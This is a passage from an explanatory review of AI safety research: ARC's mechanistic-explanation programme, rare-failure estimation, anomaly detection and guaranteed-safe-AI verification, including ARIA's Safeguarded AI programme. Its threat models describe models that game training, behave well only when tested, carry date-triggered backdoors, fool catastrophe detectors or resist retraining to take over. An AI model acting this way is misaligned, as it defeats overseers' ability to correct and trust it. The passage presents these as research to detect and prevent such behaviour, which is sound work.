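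Proof systems in which a weak computer checks the work of a powerful, untrusted one are a closer comparison than encryption. The checker rejects false claims with high probability whatever the powerful computer does, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about how that computer learned. Debate gives up some of that protection because the judge depends on a second AI system being a capable and willing opponent, but it can handle questions that nobody knows how to state formally. RESI lists verification and delegation among its possible first topics, and also wants to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine models, tools and institutions into larger systems. So far it has published aims but no theorems of its own about AI systems.

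Factoring is believed to be hard because capable people have tried for decades to solve it and failed. UK AISI has proposed testing alignment methods in a similar way. One team would give a model misaligned goals, using any data and training methods it liked within a limit on computing power. A second team, without knowing what the first had done, would apply the alignment method, and both would then measure how much of the bad behaviour remained. A long record of failed attacks would be valuable, but it would cover only goals that people had planted, and goals that arise on their own in training might be harder to remove.

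## The view that trained networks must be explained mechanistically

Debate theorems treat an AI system as a player and don't describe what happens inside it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, instead want to derive a network's behaviour from its weights, including behaviour that no test has yet produced. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) argues for this work and explains why he has come back to run the organisation.

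### Christiano's case

Developers who catch a model cheating can train it on new situations that penalise the cheating. Christiano worries that the model may still seek reward and have learned only to avoid penalties. This might matter little in a weak system, but a powerful one could avoid penalties by stopping people from noticing what it had done, or from retraining it if they noticed.

A model with long-term goals might look even better. If its goal is to be deployed as widely as possible, it will behave well in every evaluation it recognises. If training happens to push a clever model towards such a goal, its scores rise, so training reinforces the change. Further training may then make the model smarter without correcting the goal. A behavioural loss, a training score computed from what the model does, can't distinguish these models as long as they act alike in training. Christiano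 therefore wants a loss that depends on what a model would do outside training, which requires predicting that from its mechanism.

Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before anyone reaches broadly superhuman AI. By "break down" he means that developers can't use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without having it take over. The other 70 to 80 percent includes cases where developers have methods that work in principle but apply them badly, so it is not the probability of a safe outcome. One reader replied that the methods companies use are little more than reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards, and that none has a real chance of scaling. Christiano counts those among the existing methods and thinks developers could push them much further.

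If the methods break down, Christiano expects many of them to fail together. Training-gaming might emerge in very capable models however developers set up training. Monitoring fails once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Better detection would reveal the problem but not fix it. Existing work would then give researchers months or years to find another approach, and he wants some of that thinking done in advance.

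ARC's plan is to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and train the network on those predictions. To achieve its most ambitious goals, ARC would need an automatic and efficient way to explain trained models, including models trained on real-world data, and would have to use the resulting estimates to answer questions it can't answer by sampling. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving those goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Counting smaller benefits as well, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to lower the risk of AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

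### From proofs to heuristic arguments

The strongest explanation of a network's behaviour would be a proof. Jason Gross and colleagues attempted such proofs in "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest number in a short list. They also devised 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a minimum accuracy.

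The crudest proof runs the network on every input. If each input is four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and each additional number multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the network finds its answer. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. Their main difficulty was that small errors build up from step to step and have no pattern that a proof could use.

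Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors of up to 0.001 each. Without more information about the errors, a proof must allow for a total of 10, since they might all have the same sign. If their signs are independent, the total is typically no more than about 0.1. A heuristic argument uses the second figure, which is a reasonable estimate but not a certain bound, and which someone can revise on learning that the errors are related.

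Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu called this way of reasoning the presumption of independence in a 2022 paper. Mathematicians already use it, for example to estimate how many twin primes there are. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)², which predicts about 6,200 pairs below a million and infinitely many in all. The actual count below a million is 8,169. The two numbers are related, because if x is odd then so is x + 2. Allowing for this and the similar effects of 3, 5 and larger primes raises the prediction to about 8,250.

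### Counting prime factors

Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, illustrates the difference between this kind of reasoning and sampling with another question about primes. What fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors? Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Each number gets a value of +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, and the task is to estimate the average.

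Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 even and 480 odd. If even numbers count as +1 and odd numbers as −1, the estimated average is 40/1,000 = 0.04, which means an estimated 52 percent of the numbers are even. This estimate assumes that the billion unchecked numbers resemble the thousand checked ones.

A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that each value is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and is unrelated to the others. The checked numbers contribute 40 to the total, and all the others are expected to contribute zero. The estimated average is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004, so the estimated fraction is 50.000002 percent.

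If the presumption is right, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, and the mechanistic estimate is off by about that much. Sampling is typically off by 0.03, a thousand times more. Number theorists have proved that the average approaches zero in the long run. The unproved Riemann hypothesis would imply that the values cancel about as well as coin flips do.

If the function instead always equals +1, for a reason nobody has noticed, all 1,000 checks give +1. Sampling gives the correct average of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 1,000/2³⁰, about one in a million. More checks barely improve the mechanistic estimate, which stays wrong until someone supplies the reason.

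That is plainly a defect for this function, but ARC accepts it because the same rule protects against a network that behaves well whenever someone is testing it. Under this rule, a thousand good answers are no evidence about the network's other answers. The rule also applies inside the network, so if two neurons are active together on a hundred samples, a mechanistic estimate may not assume that they generally are.

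The approach can only work if there is always an explanation to find, so ARC relies on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that a striking mathematical pattern has an explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely true of all computations, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every such surprise. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, is less sure. He cites the Hadamard conjecture that, for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Most mathematicians expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't find a simple reason for it.

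### The Matching Sampling Principle

ARC also needs a standard for how good an explanation has to be, and since 2025 that standard has been sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the Matching Sampling Principle. For every type of network there should be an estimator that takes the weights, an explanation of their structure and a tolerance ε. For any weights, some explanation no longer than a constant times the length of the weights should let the estimator meet these conditions:

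- it takes no longer than a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what averaging 1/ε² random samples would achieve;
- it is mechanistic.

For example, with ε = 0.01, the estimator has to do as well as 10,000 samples in about the time it takes to run them.

An explanation could simply contain the answer to a question about the network, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for randomly chosen questions. A second version of the principle says that for any training process, another process should be able to monitor it and build an adequate explanation in about the same time. Training would then take roughly twice as much compute, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. This is the version that matters for safety, but it is also less likely to be true. Christiano thinks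 there is a less than 50% chance that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it by training.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so for now people can prove or refute only particular cases of the principle, not the whole. ARC also promises only to match sampling, because part of what a network computes may have no structure to exploit. It hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but this doesn't follow from the principle.

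### Failures too rare to sample

An event with probability p per run happens about once every 1/p runs. Even after 1/p runs, there is a 37 percent chance that it hasn't happened. Measuring p to within about 10 percent takes 100/p runs. If a model fails catastrophically once in a billion runs, a developer who tests it a million times will almost certainly see no catastrophic failures.

ARC gives an example of how structure could help. Suppose a detector calls an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million runs, while observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸, or some 30,000 years at a million runs per second. But if the network has a mechanism that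 makes the conditions occur together, the probability could be as high as one in a million, so the explanation has to capture any such mechanism.

Failures that are rare in testing can become common in use. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Few test inputs today would trigger the failure, but nearly all inputs in 2032 would. Ordinary training corrects only failures that occur during training. With a good estimate of a failure's probability, developers could train the model to make the failure less likely without ever having seen it.

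### Following a distribution through a network

ARC's most developed method, cumulant propagation, is meant to find a network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it. It applies to multilayer perceptrons, the simplest standard networks. Each layer of a multilayer perceptron multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Cumulant propagation starts with a summary of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes that summary.

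In a small example, the input x follows the standard normal distribution. The first layer computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the second computes ReLU(a − b). Both a and b have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If they were independent, a − b would have mean 0 and variance 0.682. Treating a − b as normal then gives an average output of 0.399 × √0.682 = 0.329.

The right answer is 0.399, because a − b is x. The estimate was wrong because a and b come from the same input, and when one is positive the other is zero. Their covariance, which measures how they vary together, is −0.159. Including it raises the variance of a − b to 1 and makes the estimate exact.

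Means and covariances are the first two orders of a series of statistics called cumulants. The third and higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more orders makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks, but the computation required grows quickly. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 65,000 covariances, 17 million third-order cumulants and 4 billion fourth-order ones.

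### Results for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a method with a proof. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and random weights, as they are before training. When the required squared error ε² is at most about 1/n², where n is the width of the layers, the paper's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². Ignoring constants, the algorithm is n times faster. When a larger error is acceptable, the paper proves only that its method can match sampling.

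The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The method also does badly in narrow networks. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current programs spend most of their running time on steps that add little to that count.

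To study rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did. They used 205 random networks of width 256 and about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The mechanistic method had a relative error of under 30 percent at probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million, and it beat all the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

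This is the best evidence so far for ARC's approach. It shows that a method can accurately estimate the probability of a rare event without an example of it. But the accuracy guarantee is an average over random weights, and training selects weights that are far from random. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to copy a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are partly trained.

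### Results for trained networks

ARC has achieved much less with trained networks, even very small ones. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Large language models have billions of parameters and can do these tasks easily.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Researchers derived this error rate almost exactly by working out where the network's output changes from one answer to the other. This took a few operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

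ARC also measures, in bits, how much an explanation leaves to chance. Each fact about the weights that could easily have been otherwise adds to the total, and a yes-or-no fact adds one bit. In the 10-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the weights add 14 bits. Comparisons in four regions of the input add another 4, and the close match of two numbers in each of two further regions adds 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much selection as training applied to the weights, so ARC considers this network fully understood.

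A network with 32 parameters handles lists of three with 98.5 percent accuracy. ARC's researchers can estimate that accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does, and they think they more or less understand the network. They have not matched this result for a network with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten with 95.3 percent accuracy. They worked out what several of its 16 neurons compute and used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But they could not turn this partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

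One reader of Christiano's post claims to have computed that accuracy exactly from the weights. The code is private, and the reported figure matches a sampling estimate to six decimal places. Such a close match would be likely only with more than 100 billion independent samples, so the two calculations may have used the same inputs. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone.

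Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried a related approach on transformers with one to four layers, comparing two ways of estimating the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output, samples them more often and corrects for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the signals inside the network and extends it to values too rare to observe. Both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better, which counts against ARC's approach, at least in this early form. But importance sampling must find inputs that trigger the failure, and it might never find one if the trigger were as hard to guess as a password.

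In 2025, ARC also reported progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but not a complete solution. It has since opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. Nobody has published a mechanistic estimate of how often a deployed language model would do anything dangerous.

### Weights that conceal their structure

Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting a program so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC would avoid this by watching the network train and recording each piece of structure as it forms, so its methods would have to be in place from the start of training. Matolcsi points out that a company that wanted to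 keep building on a base model it had already trained would have to start again from scratch.

A model could also learn to exploit errors in the estimator. When a reader raised this, Christiano replied that a mechanistic loss, unlike a behavioural one, can penalise a model for what it would do outside training. That is true if the estimate is accurate, but training a model to have a low estimated chance of catastrophe also favours weights for which the estimate is too low, just as RLHF favours answers that the reward model overrates. An estimator that is accurate on average over random weights could still fail badly on weights selected this way. ARC accepts that it needs an estimator that stays accurate under such selection, but it doesn't have one for trained networks.

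Small probabilities make this harder. An estimate that can be off by one in a million is of little use for a catastrophe with a probability of one in a billion.

### Facts about the world

So far, ARC has mostly studied inputs with a simple mathematical description. Nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people will ask a chatbot, and analysing the model's weights won't reveal what share of them are about homework. ARC would learn such facts from samples and use mechanistic reasoning only for the model. Winer justifies this by arguing that training has optimised the model to look good to us, and possibly to deceive us, while nature has not been optimised to deceive anyone. This seems right for data about the weather, but less so for text from the internet, because AI models wrote some of it.

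In simple cases, ARC knows how to combine the two. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean. One can estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the model's average output for that distribution. This makes better use of the samples than running each one through the model and averaging the results.

Matolcsi thinks the programme is most likely to fail on real data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the network contains no deeper reason. An explanation of the model therefore has to take some facts of this kind as given. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" can also be taken as given, the explanation leaves out the behaviour it was supposed to examine.

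Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC no longer allows unexplained facts about the computation, only about the data. The method should give priority to simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is very short to state, while a claim that some model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. This is a clearer rule than ARC had when Matolcsi worked there, but ARC has not yet tested it on a network trained on real data.

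### Deciding what to estimate

Even with a perfect estimator, someone must choose which probability to estimate. ARC imagines a catastrophe detector, for instance a group of AI models that spend a long time investigating each output. A model smarter than its detector could learn to fool it. Christiano suggests estimating the probability that investigating an incident would reveal something horribly wrong. The estimator would never identify a takeover attempt as such, but the probability should rise sharply during one. This works unless the model can also hide its actions from the investigation, a case that Christiano says needs more philosophical work.

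Another reader objected that alignment isn't a property of weights. Whether an assistant has served someone's intentions depends on what that person wanted, what they misunderstood and who else was affected, and none of this is in the network. This is a strong objection to any plan to classify a model as aligned or misaligned by inspecting it. It is weaker for narrow questions that people can define in advance, such as whether a system copied files it had no permission to read, and the reader accepts that mechanistic methods could help with those. Winer calls the choice of what to align a system to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

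Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to avoid some of these definitions. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and an AI system that predicts what the security cameras will show. The cameras can show the diamond because it is there or because someone has tampered with them. If developers understood why the system normally predicts a diamond, they could flag any case where it predicted one for a different reason, without defining tampering.

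It is hard to say what counts as a different reason. Every input affects a network slightly differently, and most of the differences are harmless. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture and that he can't begin to say how it would work, so ARC has mostly set it aside. Others have tested practical versions on language models that researchers had trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports that some detectors did very well on some tasks but none worked for all models and tasks. The paper suggests that such detectors may already be useful in low-stakes settings, but not in high-stakes ones.

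### A test for the programme

Matolcsi gives ARC's full plan roughly no chance of success, while Christiano gives it 10 percent. Besides the issue of real data, Matolcsi's main concern was how an explanation-finding algorithm would select what to work on. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search for the best explanation might use up its time rediscovering Newton's theory before reaching the parts of the network that matter for deception.

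Christiano says ARC's newer plan removes this problem. The explanation would describe the structure that training put into the network and would be about as large as the network. Estimators would handle unstructured details by computing for longer, so nobody would have to choose in advance which facts to explain. Matolcsi replied that he no longer follows the work closely enough to judge. The new plan is even more ambitious than the old one but easier to test, because in a purely mathematical task ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling something a brute fact.

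Matolcsi had already said that he would be extremely impressed by a single method that could explain several trained networks doing different mathematical tasks, and that this would at least partly change his mind. ARC doesn't have such a method, and its best analysis of the second-largest-number task stops somewhere between 32 and 432 parameters. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

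## The view that AI outputs should be verified against a model of the world

Advocates of verification would check what a network proposes to do without explaining the network itself, whereas ARC's researchers want to explain it so that they can predict what it will do. Checking a proposed action requires a mathematical model of the surroundings, because the same action can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

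Proponents of this view think an AI system's surroundings may be much easier to describe than its neural network. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write out what a strong chess program has learned. Proponents also expect verification to save work, since engineers with a good model of a power grid can check every new AI system against it, while testers have to start again each time. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

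### World model, specification and verifier

The world model predicts what an AI system's output would lead to, and the safety specification states which of those outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks the output, or the whole system, against both and issues a certificate, such as a proof. A proof can be checked mechanically even if finding it took enormous effort, so people could accept one from an AI system they don't trust.

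Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety it would give if it worked:

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect, perhaps machine-learned, that experts have audited | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics, or a specification that must hold in every possible world |
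| Safety specification (levels 0–7) | None, or the intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties, or logical formulas in which a network interprets words such as "harm" | A complete statement of everything people want in every context |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | None, or ad hoc tests | Automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every input if they ran forever | A proven limit on the probability of failure, ideally with a proof short enough for people to read |

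They consider a verifier strong if it is at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier may not have finished its search, but it can report how much remains. A single system can mix levels, modelling its machinery exactly and the people around it loosely. For people, they suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for all of them. Infra-Bayesianism uses sets of possibilities in much the same way.

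The most demanding part of their definition is that the world model must include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should overstate what might happen.

### A battery controller

Suppose a neural network controls a large battery that is dangerous to charge beyond 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Once a minute, the network sets the charging power to a whole number of kilowatts (kW). The charger can change its power by at most 1 kW per minute. These numbers are invented, but the method is standard in control engineering.

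The system's state is the charge c and the power p. In the world model, if the network picks a new power p′, the charge a minute later is c + p′/60. The forbidden region contains every state with c above 100.

Watching the charge alone isn't enough. If the battery holds 99 kWh and is charging at 30 kW, it takes in another 7.25 kWh even if the charger powers down as fast as it can. A barrier certificate is a function that separates the states the system can reach from the forbidden ones. One that works here is

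B(c, p) = c + p(p − 1)/120 − 100.

The middle term is the energy the battery would still take in while the charger powers down, so a positive B means that overcharging has become unavoidable. A small program sits between the network and the charger. Each minute, it calculates what B would be after the network's choice. If the answer is zero or less, the program accepts the choice. Otherwise it lowers the power by 1 kW, or leaves it at zero if it is already there. The proof has three steps:

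- The battery starts in a state where B is at most zero.
- In every forbidden state, B is above zero, because p(p − 1) is never negative for a whole number p.
- B never crosses zero. The program accepts only choices that keep B at or below zero, and lowering the power by 1 kW leaves B unchanged, because the charge rises by (p − 1)/60 and the middle term falls by the same amount.

So the charge never exceeds 100 kWh, however long the system runs. For example, at 92.5 kWh and 30 kW, B is −0.25. Staying at 30 kW would raise B to 0.25, so the program steps down to 29 kW.

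The proof holds for any network, even one trained to overcharge the battery, because it depends only on the small program and the world model. It doesn't cover a charger that gets stuck at 30 kW, or an old battery whose safe limit has dropped to 90 kWh. Engineers can allow for some errors in advance. If the charge sensor can be wrong by up to 2 kWh, replacing 100 with 98 in the program restores the guarantee. The specification covers only charge, so it doesn't rule out a faulty cell catching fire at 60 kWh, and a battery that never charges also satisfies it.

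### Proofs about larger systems

A person can find this barrier by hand, but not one for a power grid, which has far too many variables. Researchers can instead train a second network to serve as the certificate and then check that it meets the three conditions. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Nora Ammann calls such networks neural certificates. Finding them is the hard part, which AI does, and the program that checks them can stay small.

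Even so, the check is difficult for a neural network. Each ReLU neuron is either active or at zero, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Their program verified networks of 300 neurons from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Newer tools handle much larger image classifiers, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether tiny changes to one picture can change its label.

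Language models are far larger. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what the tools can usefully verify. He adds that proofs often treat a network's rounded numbers as exact, so their conclusions may not apply to the program that runs. These limits don't affect the battery proof, which ignores the network's weights, and they are a good reason to check outputs in cases where a small program can override the network.

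### Proof as the only path to control

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They expect a hostile AI system to find and exploit the weakness if no proof of safety exists.

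Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, powerful chips would run only programs that carry a proof that they meet agreed standards. DNA synthesisers and drones would also require proofs before acting, so a terrorist who used AI to design a virus would be blocked at several stages. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the programs in powerful deployed systems to be mostly ordinary code rather than neural networks. Developers would use neural networks to discover algorithms, then have AI rewrite the algorithms as code with proofs attached.

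Nothing can do what is provably impossible, but a proof applies to a physical machine only as far as the machine matches its description. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physics of their hardware. In some memory chips, for instance, reading one row of cells very rapidly can change the contents of the next row, which a proof about the software doesn't cover. The claim that proof is "the only path" to a guarantee is also close to true by definition if a guarantee has to be a proof, but this doesn't show that other kinds of evidence could never justify enough confidence.

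### A bound when nobody knows the right model

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask what a verifier can guarantee when the correct world model is unknown. If the verifier averages the predictions of all candidate theories, the incorrect ones can outweigh the correct one's warning of danger. If it always uses the most alarming prediction, a single absurd theory can block every action. They would use the most alarming prediction among the theories that are still plausible.

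The verifier begins with a list of theories and a prior probability for each, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Suppose the true theory has prior probability w, and α is less than δ × w. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

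true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

The proof uses the fact that the true theory generated the data, so Bayesian updating has at most a δ chance of ever lowering that theory's probability below δ times its prior. If its probability never falls that low, it always stays above α. The true theory is then always kept, because the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1.

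Unlike the classical statistical bounds, this one doesn't require independent data from a fixed distribution, so it still holds when conditions change. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler version for independent data, in which the verifier eventually needs to consult only one cautious theory. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this requires.

The general bound is too cautious. With w = 1/1,000 and δ = 0.01, α must be below 1/100,000, so the verifier may reject an action because a very unlikely theory predicts harm. Learning theorists often halve a theory's prior for each extra bit needed to write it down. A theory 100 bits long then has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and α must be below 10⁻³². A description of the real world would need far more than 100 bits, so for almost any action, at least one theory that the verifier had kept would probably predict harm.

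The paper's experiment shows the same problem on a small scale. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines their average rewards, so there are 1,024 theories. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the device explodes, which makes the most rewarding actions the most dangerous. The guardrail prevented most deaths when α was close to 0, but it also rejected almost every action. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories. With equal priors, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about one in a thousand, where the guardrail is very cautious.

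The true theory must also be on the list. Another difficulty is that the theories "harm has occurred" and "someone has recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the verifier keeps both theories. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the verifier can reject the first attempt to tamper. This is an advantage over a reward model, which has to use one interpretation.

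### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes this kind of guardrail as part of a larger plan. The plan is to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. Researchers could also use the Scientist AI to generate and test hypotheses.

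The bound applies to ideal Bayesian probabilities, which a trained network can only approximate. Bengio and colleagues list this gap among their open problems, and ask how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate. The asymptotic guarantee in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* closes the gap only in the limit, so it doesn't show how wrong any particular predictor is. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions why anyone would use an untrusted agent if the guardrail checking it has to be as intelligent as the agent.

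### The gap between the model and the world

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and thinks it should be one of the methods researchers pursue. But he objects that a world model, a specification and a verifier only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather put that effort into asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Andrew Dickson develops this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proofs ruled out certain internal faults in the program but did not cover the landing itself. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of that risk.

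Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A synthesiser that had to prove a new DNA sequence harmless to people would need to predict its effects on a whole body over years. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson also points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. They can't tell at all if the system is a chatbot on a distant server.

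One commenter replied that Dalrymple and colleagues asked for less, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That is far more feasible, but it wouldn't stop a new virus designed by an AI system. Their paper also proposes the harder version, in which an AI system verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below some limit. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's verification programme, answered Dickson's complaint that advocates promise failure rates of zero. He said that a specification can include probabilities, so a guarantee may permit a small, stated risk.

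Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, gave a longer defence in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a world model has to be sound but not exact. Engineers can rely on a true prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without knowing the temperature or every detail of the starting conditions. A verifier can check that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety, as the barrier B does for the battery, so it doesn't have to predict far ahead. A monitor can then compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup when they diverge.

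This answer works well for machines whose physical limits are known, but much less well for people. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a commenter asked how anyone could produce a model of human psychology that is sound in this sense. A model that allowed a reader to do anything after reading a message would be sound, but no message would pass verification. The guarantee is conditional on the model, and monitoring tests whether the model holds, so another comment on Ammann's reply goes too far in arguing that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But monitoring helps only if it reveals an error in the model before the damage is irreversible.

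Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated doubts about world models, and one of their three replies is to include the model's error in the guarantee. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that bound is 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. However, an AI system that searches many plans for one that passes verification may select a plan the model is wrong about, so ε would have to allow for that search.

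They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate model of the relevant part of the world must be possible. But a guarantee has to cover every plan that might work, whereas an attacker needs only one that does. Finally, they point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs states them openly. This is an advantage because critics can examine the assumptions, but it doesn't make them true.

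Verification already works for rules that are easy to state. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested AI agents on domain-specific tasks, with and without programs that enforced explicit rules. Without the programs, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 to 78 percent of runs. The programs made such violations impossible by construction, and agents completed their tasks at least as well with them as without. The result covers only requirements that someone can write as a rule, which excludes requirements such as "do not mislead the patient."

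### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, planned to test the original idea in practice through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which Dalrymple first directed. The programme's 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

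ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the agency would stop investing in specialised AI systems built to use its verification tools, and would instead make the tools broader and more powerful. General AI models had improved faster than ARIA expected. ARIA later cancelled a planned second call for projects on physical systems, though existing projects continued. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Dalrymple has since changed his estimate of the risk from AI.

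Ammann set out the new plan in May 2026. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools. It judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has since put £22 million into eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

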